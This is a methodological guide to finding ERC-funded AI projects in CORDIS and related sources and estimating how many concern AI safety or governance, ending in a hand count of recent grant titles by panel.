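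CORDIS does not show which panel funded a project, but a reader can find this by exporting the dashboard's list for one panel, such as SH2, and matching it to the results of a CORDIS query by acronym and title. The dashboard also covers evaluated proposals, but in less detail than funded projects.

The bulk files on data.europa.eu, the EU's open data site, contain all the projects of a framework programme. Searching them with a spreadsheet or a short program avoids stemming, so the reader can look for "explainable" without also finding "explain", and for "AI" only in capitals. The reader can also count all ERC grants in a given year, which is necessary for estimating a topic's share of them. Horizon 2020 has a separate file of ERC principal investigators, according to the Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Research Projects Under Horizon 2020 (2014-2020)*.

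A row in these files is not always a separate project. In one copy of the Horizon Europe data, the Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Research Projects Under HORIZON EUROPE (2021-2027)*, the "projects" table has 104,560 rows and a column for the participating organisation, so a grant with two participants would take up two rows. Counting rows in a table like this would count COHUBICOL twice, because it has partners in Brussels and Nijmegen. Using only the host's funding figure would leave out a fifth of the grant, because the host university in Brussels receives about €1.96 million and Radboud University in Nijmegen about €0.53 million.

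The ERC Research Information System (ERIS) lets users search, chart and cluster projects, and includes the labels from Mapping Frontier Research, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Research Information System* page. It requires an EU Login account, according to EU-Büro's *ERIS has its new version*. Clustering may turn up relevant projects that use unexpected words. The labels are a less reliable filter because many of the ERC's AI projects in health lack an AI label.

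### Finding the newest grants

New winners do not appear on CORDIS straight away. CORDIS takes its project data from the Commission's internal systems and bases it on the signed grant agreement, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, warns in *How to use CORDIS* that there may be a further delay after signature. The bulk files can lag further because the Publications Office produces them monthly.

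For the latest round, the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) is a better source than CORDIS. Published in September, it gives each winning project's acronym, title and panel. It has no abstracts, so a reader can mark likely grants by title and look up their acronyms on CORDIS later.

The year in the call identifier is the best one to use when comparing grants by year. JUDGEASSIST won its grant in the 2025 call but runs from 2026 to 2031, so a search by start date would put it in a different year from the ERC's list of winners.

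## What share of ERC AI grants concern safety or governance

The ERC's summary of its 2024 mapping, a "first analysis" of its AI portfolio, gives neither a count nor a share of grants concerning safety or governance. The report on AI in health, the only one about AI among the newest titles on the *ERC publications* page, doesn't count them either. A published figure could still exist in the full mapping, where the chapters on policy and ethics are the obvious places to look, or in an independent study of CORDIS data.

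Without a published figure, readers have to estimate the share themselves. They need a rule for which grants count as safety or governance, a search whose errors they have measured, and the total number of AI grants in the same years and subjects as the search.

### A rule for deciding which grants count

It is best to keep two counts:

- The **narrow count** includes only safety-related grants, those whose main research question is the safety or governance of AI.
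- The **broad count** includes all of those, plus grants for which this is one stated aim among others. The abstract has to describe some work towards the aim. A last sentence promising "trustworthy AI" is not enough.

Four kinds of project are hard to place:

- **An accurate medical model that is also interpretable.** This belongs only in the broad count, because the main question is medical. A similar case from biology is TRANS-DECODE, an Advanced Grant whose title promises "Predictive, Interpretable and Generative Models" of how cells regulate mRNA. If "interpretable" only means that the model should teach biologists something about cells, the project belongs in neither count.
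- **Formal verification of ordinary software.** This belongs in neither count, however much it does for safety, because the system under test is not AI. StrongMC, a Consolidator Grant on model checking, is probably an example. It would count if the abstract said that the method was for neural networks.
- **A law project on AI in courts.** JUDGEASSIST belongs in the narrow count because its main question is how such AI should work. A project that uses AI to search old rulings belongs in neither.
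- **A study of platform work.** Suppose a sociologist studies couriers who get their jobs through an app. The project belongs in the narrow count if it mainly asks how to make the app's decisions fair or accountable, and only in the broad count if that is one aim of a wider study. If it is about pay and unions, it belongs in neither.

Ideally, two people classify the same abstracts separately and then compare their results. If they disagree about a fifth of the grants, the estimated share can't be more precise than that, however good the search was.

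### Estimating the share from a search

A database search returns some irrelevant grants and misses some relevant ones. Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant grants that the search finds. Together they correct the number of hits:

```
relevant grants = hits × precision / recall
share = relevant grants / all AI grants
```

As an example with invented figures, a search might return 200 hits with a precision of 0.6, so 120 of them are relevant. If recall is 0.8, those 120 are 80% of the relevant grants, and the full number is 120 / 0.8 = 150. That is 14.3% of the ERC's 1,048 AI projects.

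The result depends heavily on the two rates. With the same 200 invented hits, the share comes out as follows:

| | Recall 0.6 | Recall 0.8 | Recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision 0.4** | 12.7% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| **Precision 0.6** | 19.1% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| **Precision 0.8** | 25.4% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

Precision is the easier rate to measure because one person can read the abstracts of all 200 hits. The remaining uncertainty is in judging which grants concern safety or governance.

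Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on grants the search did not find. One way to estimate it is to collect fresh test grants from another source, such as the lists of winners, and see how many the search returns. If it found 16 out of 20, the best estimate of recall would be 0.8, but with so few grants the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.58 to 0.92. In the invented example, this uncertainty alone would put the share between 12.5% and about 20%.

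### Problems with the denominator

The ERC's list stops at the 2022 calls, but a CORDIS search today would also return newer grants such as JUDGEASSIST. To calculate the share, the reader therefore has to limit the search to the calls on the list or use a total that includes the newer grants.

The ERC's list may also omit some relevant grants, most likely in law and philosophy. Suppose 30 of the 150 grants in the example were not on the list. Dividing 150 by 1,048 would be wrong, because the numerator would include grants that the denominator leaves out. The reader could drop the 30 from the numerator and get 120 / 1,048, or 11.5%, or add them to the denominator and get 150 / 1,078, or 13.9%. The second figure is better for a question about all ERC research on AI, though its denominator still leaves out any other AI projects missing from the list.

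The share also depends on whether the reader counts grants or money. The Synergy Grants in the European Research Council's *Synergy Grants 2026* (2026) average about €10.4 million, roughly six times the average Starting Grant in the same year. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI grants, 95 are Starting Grants and five are Synergy Grants. If 14 of the Starting Grants and none of the Synergy Grants are safety-related, the share is 14% by number but only 11% by money. If one Synergy Grant is safety-related too, the share is 15% by number and 16% by money.

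### A hand count of recent winners

The titles and panels on the ERC's lists of winners allow a small count that does not depend on CORDIS. The count here covers three sets of grants:

- 37 additional Starting Grants that the European Research Council listed in November 2026
- the 421 Starting Grants on the European Research Council's main list from September 2026
- 349 Consolidator Grants from the 2025 call, a total given by the university alliance EUTOPIA (2025). The titles are in the European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025), which has a separate part for each domain.

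That makes 807 grants. A title counts as AI if it contains "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning" or "language model". This rule is crude, but anyone can repeat it with a text search. Twenty-seven titles match: three in the November list, 17 in the September list and seven among the Consolidator Grants. None of the seven is in the European Research Council's list for the life sciences.

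Twelve of the 27 belong in the broad count, judging by their titles, and seven of those also belong in the narrow count. Some of the titles below are shortened.

| Project | Title | Panel | List | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoAlign | Efficient Algorithms for Pluralistic Large Language Model Alignment | PE6 | Starting, November | Narrow |
| DataProvenance4GenAI | Data Provenance for Generative Artificial Intelligence | PE6 | Starting, November | Narrow |
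| ALIGNING-AI | Governing Generative AI from the Inside and Out | SH2 | Starting, September | Narrow |
| REALM | Foundations for Reliable Language Model Reasoning via Inductive Biases | PE6 | Starting, September | Narrow |
| AutoBayes | Unlocking Reliable Small-data AI through Bayesian Deep Learning | PE6 | Starting, September | Narrow |
| COMFORMAL | Computational Foundations of Reliable Machine Learning | PE6 | Consolidator | Narrow |
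| JUDGEASSIST | A framework for principled AI-assisted judicial decision-making | SH2 | Consolidator | Narrow |
| CODA | Certified and Optimal Decision-making with AI systems | PE6 | Starting, November | Broad only |
| CoGenT | Understanding Computation and Generalization in Transformer-based Language Models | PE6 | Starting, September | Broad only |
| RAPTURE | Reaching AI Projections Trustworthy for Unseen Rainfall Extremes | PE10 | Starting, September | Broad only |
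| WoM-BaM | World Models in Brains and Machines | LS5 | Starting, September | Broad only |
| RecodingJustice | Recoding Criminal Justice in the Age of Generative AI Disruption | SH2 | Consolidator | Broad only |

AlgoAlign is plainly safety research, since "pluralistic" suggests that it is about aligning language models with the values of different people. Some of the other grants were closer calls, including DataProvenance4GenAI. It is in the narrow count because the main use of a record of where data came from is probably to hold the makers or users of an AI system to account. RAPTURE could arguably move from the wider count to the narrow one, but its main question seems to be about rainfall. WoM-BaM is in the wider count because its subtitle includes "Robust Planning in Artificial Intelligence".

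The other 15 AI titles belong in neither count: Causal-AIM, ErgCRL and GDLNeuralArt (PE6), UNMASK and ARTEMIS (PE2), DISC and ML4MetaLigM (PE5), PhaseShift (PE7), ILMATICS (PE10), ARETEOS (LS7), PACE (SH5), AI-AUTH and THINKMETAL (SH7), and APORIA and CHAINS (SH8). Most apply AI to another field, such as particle physics or chemistry. AI-AUTH, on anti-democratic politics in the age of AI, is the most debatable exclusion because its title mentions a danger but not how to govern it.

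BICORE, an SH2 project in the November list, is not among the 27. Its title, "Biological Computing as an Object of Regulation", clearly shows that it is about governing a technology, but computing with biological material is not necessarily AI. If the abstract connects biological computing to AI, BICORE would belong in the narrow count.

The totals by panel are:

| Panel | AI titles | Narrow count | Broad count |
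|---|---|---|---|
| PE6 (computer science) | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| SH2 (politics and law) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PE10 (earth system science) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| LS5 (neuroscience) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other panels | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **7** | **12** |

These totals exclude Advanced Grants because the Advanced Grant count covers only the physical sciences and engineering, which would include few governance projects. The ERC's list for that domain has 124 grants from the 2025 call. Four have an AI term in the title (PHYSIA, ARCADE, GENESIS and LightSensorAI), but none has a safety aim in its title. At least one Advanced Grant in the social sciences, ABDICATE, could well be relevant. This SH3 project, on the ERC's list for all domains, studies how general-purpose AI changes the way people form beliefs.

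### How far to trust the hand count

The narrow count is 26% of the 27 AI titles and the broad count is 44%. Both shares are very uncertain. If the titles were a random sample from a much larger set of similar grants, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 13% to 45% for the narrow share and 28% to 63% for the broad one. These intervals don't account for errors in judging which grants to count. Three of the seven narrow grants were included because of the word "reliable", which may only mean "accurate". Without them, the narrow share would be 15%.

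A bigger problem with comparing these shares to the ERC's portfolio is that the ERC defines AI more broadly than a title search does. Only 3% of the 807 grants have an AI term in the title, whereas the ERC classed nearly 15% of its projects as AI in 2021. If 15% of the 807 were AI projects by the ERC's definition, there would be about 121 of them. The seven narrow grants would then make up only 6% of the AI projects, and the 12 broad ones 10%.

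The 26% figure is probably too high for the ERC's definition of AI, because researchers who only use AI often leave it out of the title. The count also misses safety projects with less obvious titles, so 6% is probably too low. The firmest result is that, judging by titles alone, seven of 807 grants, or just under 1%, are mainly about AI safety or governance.

### What titles miss

The three lists have 41 projects in PE6, and only ten have an AI term in the title. Several others are almost certainly about AI. PANDORA, for example, is on "Deep Multimodal Learning", which the search rule misses because "Multimodal" separates "Deep" from "Learning". AUQuant is on measuring uncertainty in "Learning and Decision Making". A system that measures its own uncertainty is more reliable, so AUQuant could well belong in the narrow count.

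Other titles describe a safety property without naming the system. CONCISE, in PE7, is about control for "Safety-Constrained Interactive Systems", which could mean robots that learn or power grids that use no machine learning. TOURMALET, an Advanced Grant in PE6, mentions "calibration", which in machine learning usually means that a model's confidence estimates match how often it is right.

Titles in the social sciences can be just as hard to interpret. ATLANTIS, on the European Research Council's Consolidator list for that domain, aims to make "Technology-Driven Antitrust" accurate and fair. If the technology is AI, the project belongs in at least the broad count. SCI-AI has AI in its acronym but not in its title, which is about automating scientific discovery with a "Scientist in the loop". The abstract would show whether the scientist oversees the AI or just works with it.

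Reading an abstract can also rule a grant out of the count. A title may not be enough to tell whether a grant concerns safety or governance. GDLNeuralArt, for example, is about learning from the weights and internal representations of trained models, which could help people understand those models or just make them easier to reuse.

A better count would therefore start from the abstracts, at least for every grant in PE6, PE7 and SH2 to SH5, whether or not the title mentions AI. Searching by acronym alone may lead to the wrong abstract, because three projects on these lists, on automated reasoning, infinite systems and batteries, are all called POLARIS.
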